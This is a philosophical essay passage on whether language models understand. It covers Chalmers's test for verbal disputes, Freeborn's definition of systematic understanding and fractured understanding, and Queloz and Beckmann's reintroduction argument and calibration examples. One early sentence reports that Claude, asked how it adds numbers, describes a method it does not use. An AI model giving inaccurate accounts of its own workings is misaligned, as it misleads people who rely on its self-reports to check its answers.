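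Researchers know how to collect the evidence about the language model that the first three definitions require. They have some for other domains, such as GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games and the neurons that Llama uses to count months, but this evidence doesn't show whether the model understands tides. More data won't help settle the dispute over grounding, however, until people agree on which kind of connection counts.

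Even the behavioural definition is hard to apply in full, because an examiner can ask only a sample of the questions in her range. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) recommends asking for explanations as a partial remedy, since an explanation also answers many similar questions. If a model predicts a big tide on the 14th because there is a new moon that week, its explanation implies big tides at every other new moon. But this saves work only if the model's other answers follow from its explanation. When Claude explains how it adds numbers, it describes a method it doesn't use, so an examiner should also check some of the implied answers.

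### Chalmers's test for verbal disputes

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to test how much of a disagreement is about words. He calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. His first example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel but never gets behind it. People who agree on these movements can still argue over whether he "goes round" the squirrel, but they have nothing left to argue about once they say what they mean by the phrase.

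The test is to ban the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about. It can be applied to an example from van Duijn and colleagues, in which a model reads praise of a coworker that mentions only his punctuality and correctly infers that the speaker may not think much of him. They report that the field remains deeply divided over whether such a model understands what it reads.

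Suppose two linguists disagree about whether a language model understands faint praise, and they must state their disagreement without using "understand", "grasp" or "comprehend". One might predict that the model will miss the hint when the praise is unusual, as when someone praises a surgeon only for his handwriting, while the other predicts that the model will catch it. That is a factual disagreement they can test. But if they agree about what the model will do, how it works inside and whether it has experiences, they disagree only about the word.

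Some well-known disagreements about language models would remain even if the word "understanding" were banned. Gary Marcus would still say that a model effectively memorises the internet, and Geoffrey Hinton that it learns features and how they interact. Emily Bender would still say that text alone doesn't contain enough information for a system to work out what speakers mean. But the language researchers who split evenly in a 2022 survey might disagree less, because each respondent had to decide what understanding in "some nontrivial sense" meant.

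*Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) describes an imaginary chatbot, Z, that outperforms people on every task but supposedly has no experiences. Two people can accept this description and still disagree about whether Z understands. If they avoided the word "understand", both would say that Z can do everything and feels nothing, so their dispute may be only about the word. The paper argues that whether understanding requires consciousness is the question behind all discussion of whether language models truly understand. This claim is too broad, because Hinton and Marcus would still disagree about what happens inside a model even if they agreed about its experiences.

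The ban gives a less clear result when the disagreement is about consciousness. If two people disagree about whether Z feels anything, banning "feel", "experience" and "conscious" might leave them unable to state their disagreement, but that wouldn't show they were arguing about words. Chalmers thinks that some concepts are primitive, so people may have no simpler terms for them.

He also points out that verbal questions can matter a great deal. A court may have to decide what counts as murder, and the answer changes somebody's life. The word "understands" can have practical consequences too, as when a hospital buys a system because the seller says it understands medicine.

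### Freeborn's definition of systematic understanding

The philosopher David Freeborn tries to give both sides a more exact term. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, says that a system $S$ systematically understands a property $p$ of a target $T$ insofar as it meets four conditions:

1. $S$ contains a part, $M$, that works as an adequate model of some aspect of $T$.
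2. $M$ systematically tracks $p$ without memorising it.
3. "Bridge principles" connect the terms of $M$ with those of $T$.
4. $S$ can use $M$ to derive $p$, at least approximately.

For example, $S$ could be a program that predicts tides, $T$ a harbour together with the Moon and the Sun, and $p$ the height of high water. The model $M$ is adequate if it is accurate enough for the program's purpose. It may simplify or even misdescribe the ocean, just as Newton's theory was partly false.

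Freeborn explains memorising in terms of compression. A hypothesis $H$ compresses some data $D$ if

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D),$$

where $L(D)$ is the number of bits needed to list the data, $L(H)$ is the number needed to write down the hypothesis, and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number needed for whatever the hypothesis leaves out. A harbour with two tides a day has about 705 high waters a year. At 10 bits each, a list of their heights takes 7,050 bits. Suppose that a formula based on the Moon and the Sun takes 1,000 bits and leaves a 3-bit correction for each tide. The total is then $1{,}000 + 2{,}115 = 3{,}115$ bits, less than half the length of the list. A program that had merely memorised the heights would save nothing, and Freeborn treats such a program as the limiting case in which there is no systematic understanding.

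Compression is not enough, because a heuristic can compress data too. An image classifier that identifies cows by the grass behind them has found a short rule, but the wrong one. Freeborn therefore also proposes a test of robustness. Let $\hat p(S, \omega)$ be the system's prediction in situation $\omega$, and let $\pi$ be a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as giving the harbour a different name. The system should then satisfy

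$$\hat p(S, \omega) \approx \hat p(S, \pi(\omega)).$$

Someone has to decide which changes shouldn't matter, and Freeborn accepts that this choice depends on people's interests. An examiner could pick changes that give the result she wants, so she should write them down before the test.

Bridge principles are the fixed steps that turn a situation into the system's input and turn its output into a claim about the world. For a language model, they include the division of text into tokens and the rule for choosing an answer from the probabilities. They must run automatically as part of the system. Freeborn concludes that the whole deployed system, rather than the trained network alone, is often what understands. The requirement that $S$ itself derive $p$ excludes outside help. If only a researcher's probe can read the state of the harbour from a network's activity, the probe's result is evidence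 about what the network contains, but reading that state doesn't count as something the network can do.

On this definition, understanding comes in degrees. Freeborn's example is the study of planetary orbits. Tycho Brahe understood a little, because he could predict positions for a short time by interpolating between his observations. Kepler and then Newton understood more, and Carl Friedrich Gauss went further by deriving the inverse-square form of Newton's law. A field that spreads out evenly from a point crosses spheres of area $4\pi r^2$, so its strength falls with the square of the distance.

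The definition meets most of the conditions for fairness. It covers clear human cases, including tacit ones such as catching a ball, and excludes the lookup table. It also leaves open the disputed case of language models, which Freeborn postpones to future work because one would first have to find out whether they systematically understand language, and then whether this gives them any understanding of the world. But a pocket calculator seems to satisfy all four clauses of his definition when the domain is addition. He treats a small network trained on modular addition as an especially clear case of understanding, so he might accept the calculator too. Anyone who thinks a calculator clearly doesn't understand addition will find the definition too weak.

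### The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis

Freeborn hypothesizes that deep learning systems (neural networks with many layers) often have real systematic understanding, but usually in a fractured form. He compares them with an ideal of science in which a few reusable principles, stated in suitable terms, cover many cases. A typical network instead has a patchwork of rules that each work locally. Its internal variables don't match the natural variables of the domain, and it may rely on patterns that hold only in its training data. A small change that shouldn't matter can switch it from one rule to another and completely change its answer.

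A useful sign of fracture is that a model's success in one place is no evidence that it will succeed in another. Good results at Brest are evidence that the model will do well at Bristol if a single rule produces its predictions for both harbours, but not if it has a separate trick for each.

Freeborn thinks patchworks are common because training can find them easily and is under little pressure to replace them. Once a patchwork predicts well enough, the penalty that training reduces is already low, so something else has to favour a simpler solution, as weight decay did in the network that learned modular addition.

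Freeborn's examples show successes and limits. In one, he trained a network with 4,481 parameters on 262,144 points in space, each labelled with a number that is zero on the surface of a ring. Nothing in the labels specified a hole, and the network can represent only flat pieces joined together, but the surface it learned had exactly one hole, as a ring does. In another, a network that learned to predict a planet's direction straight from the date learned a patchwork. It did better when he made it use the properties of the planet's elliptical orbit, but he had supplied the right variables himself.

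Freeborn's explanation is plausible, but the few small networks he chose as illustrations can't show how common fracture is. The ring network got its global property exactly right, and the addition network ended up with one general method. He also says that most human understanding is probably piecemeal, so a patchwork alone wouldn't distinguish a machine from a person who can catch a ball but can't explain its path.

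### Whether an exact definition changes the subject

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to replacing everyday concepts with more exact ones, a method Rudolf Carnap had defended. Strawson compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. One could similarly object that people wanted to know whether machines understand, and Freeborn has told them whether machines contain compact models that make good predictions.

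Freeborn says he isn't analysing the ordinary word and that others may prefer a different notion. Replacing an ordinary notion with a new one can be worthwhile. In *Moby Dick*, which Chalmers quotes, Ishmael insists that a whale is a fish while listing its lungs and warm blood. Zoologists now use "fish" more narrowly. They changed the subject, but the new usage suits their purposes better because they can infer much more about an animal's anatomy from calling it a fish than Ishmael could.

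The objection is right when people prove a claim in the new sense of "understand" and then draw conclusions that follow only in the old one. If a network systematically understands tides in Freeborn's sense, it doesn't follow that the network can explain them to a child or has ever experienced understanding anything. His definition can't refute Searle, since Searle could accept that a program meets all four clauses and still deny that it understands.

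### Proposals to drop the word

Others would rather use the word less. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London argued that when we prompt a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it answers "Neil Armstrong", we have really asked which words are likely to follow in human text. He recommended that people keep reminding themselves how these systems work before they apply words like "knows" or "believes" to them.

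Queloz and Beckmann list Shanahan among the deflationists. But in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says he never meant to reduce models to their mathematics. He is concerned with how people use and misuse words, and he leaves plenty of room for debate about which uses are appropriate. He also points out that, strictly, "large language model" means only the function that predicts the next token, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot, though people also use the term for the larger system. This distinction supports Freeborn's view that a claim about understanding should usually be about the whole system.

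The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra was more dismissive. In a keynote address, *The threats to computing science*, he mocked Turing for looking for criteria to settle whether machines can think, a question he called "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim" (quoted in Mind Hacks, *Dijkstra on thinking machines*, 2005).

Whether a language model understands a domain is more than a question about words, because people disagree about what happens inside these models and how well they will do on new problems. People also rely on the word "understand" to predict how someone will cope with an unfamiliar problem. Dijkstra compared asking whether machines can think to asking whether submarines can swim, but the submarine question is purely verbal. Russian has a verb that covers both swimming and sailing, yet Russian and English engineers agree about how a submarine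 moves, and nobody relies on the word "swim" to predict how one will behave in unfamiliar water.

### The reintroduction argument

Queloz and Beckmann argue that anyone who has to decide whether to trust a model's output will bring the concept of understanding back under another name. Their reintroduction argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone who relies on a model has to distinguish outputs that deserve trust from outputs that don't.
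2. Purely mathematical descriptions can't do this, because "matrix multiplication" and "pattern-matching" describe good and bad outputs equally well.
3. She therefore has to distinguish between kinds of pattern-matching, such as the kind that follows the causes of a disease and the kind that follows superficial cues.
4. That distinction supports the same conclusions as the distinction between understanding and parroting.
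5. So she has reintroduced the concept of understanding, or something recognisably descended from it.

Their main example is a doctor with a puzzling patient, but they say the same of a judge considering a model's sentencing recommendations and a professor considering sending students to an AI tutor. The doctor might ask whether the diagnosis would change if the facts about the disease changed, whether it agrees with what the model says about treatment, or whether the model's method carries over to new cases. Philosophers have proposed each of these tests as the mark of understanding.

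An alternative is to give her calibrated reliability figures, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. People already rely on such figures without asking what a machine understands. If a weather service's chances of rain have proved accurate, a farmer can plan by them without understanding the forecasting software.

But calibration can hold on average and fail for a particular kind of case. Suppose a model diagnoses 1,000 patients and gives every diagnosis 95% confidence. It is right about 891 of the 900 patients with common diseases and 59 of the 100 with rare ones. Overall it is perfectly calibrated, since 950 of its 1,000 diagnoses are correct, but a doctor whose patient has a rare disease is relying on a model that is right only 59% of the time.

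One could calculate separate figures for each disease, but the doctor doesn't yet know which disease her patient has. She could instead group patients by symptoms, which she can observe, but the groups would then be small. If the records contain twelve patients like hers and the model was right about all of them, its true error rate for them could still be 22%, because a model with that error rate would get twelve in a row right about one time in twenty.

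A model's good record can also depend on a pattern that won't last. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It did so reliably, but partly by using the names of actors who tended to appear in positive or negative reviews. When the researchers replaced a name with one associated with the opposite verdict, the classification often flipped. Measuring the model's reliability on similar reviews would not have revealed this.

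Calibrated figures can therefore replace the concept of understanding where there are many cases and new ones resemble the old, as with daily weather forecasts. They aren't enough on their own for the doctor, who needs some reason to think the model's success will carry over to an unusual patient. Queloz and Beckmann are right that she has to consider what stays the same from one case to the next, which is usually how the model produces its answers.

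It is less clear that this amounts to the concept of understanding. The same doctor trusts a thermometer with a patient unlike any she has treated, because she knows how thermometers work, but nobody says that a thermometer understands fever. So judging that a mechanism is sound does not always reintroduce the concept. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that a thermometer has only one job, whereas the doctor expects a model to connect causes, symptoms and treatments. That is a good reply, and they claim only that her questions partly reproduce the role of the concept, but she can ask all of those questions without using the word "understanding".

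In practice, nobody can yet show her how a large model reached its diagnosis for this patient. Queloz and Beckmann suggest indirect checks that use only the model's answers. She could change something irrelevant, such as the patient's name, and see whether the diagnosis stays the same, then change a relevant symptom and see whether the diagnosis changes as it should. Passing both checks doesn't prove the method is sound, but failing either one is a good reason to distrust the answer.

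### A form of words for claims about understanding

Queloz and Beckmann's definition ties each claim to a domain, a task, a range of cases and the conditions of use. With the tolerated error and the sense of the word added, a claim takes this form:

> In the *behavioural, functional or mechanistic* sense, *this system, with these tools and settings*, understands *this domain* well enough to *do these tasks* over *this range of cases*, with *at most this error rate*.

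Lin supplies a public claim that needs rewriting. As of April 2026, the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science both told authors that these systems "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats such thinking as all or nothing, and would ask which tasks the publishers mean and how reliably a given system does them under documented conditions. For the critical half of the claim, a psychology journal could write:

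> In the behavioural sense, model X without web search does not understand experimental design in psychology well enough to referee papers. Out of 200 unpublished manuscripts, half with a serious flaw planted by specialists, it misjudges more than our own referees do.

The journal would have to run the test before publishing the second sentence, and might find it false. The tolerated error is based on the referees' own performance because they might not meet a fixed limit, such as 10%. In a 2008 study by Sara Schroter and colleagues, reviewers for a medical journal found on average fewer than three of the nine major errors planted in a paper. The rewritten claim leaves out "creative", which would need a separate test, perhaps with psychologists judging proposals for new experiments without knowing who or what wrote them.
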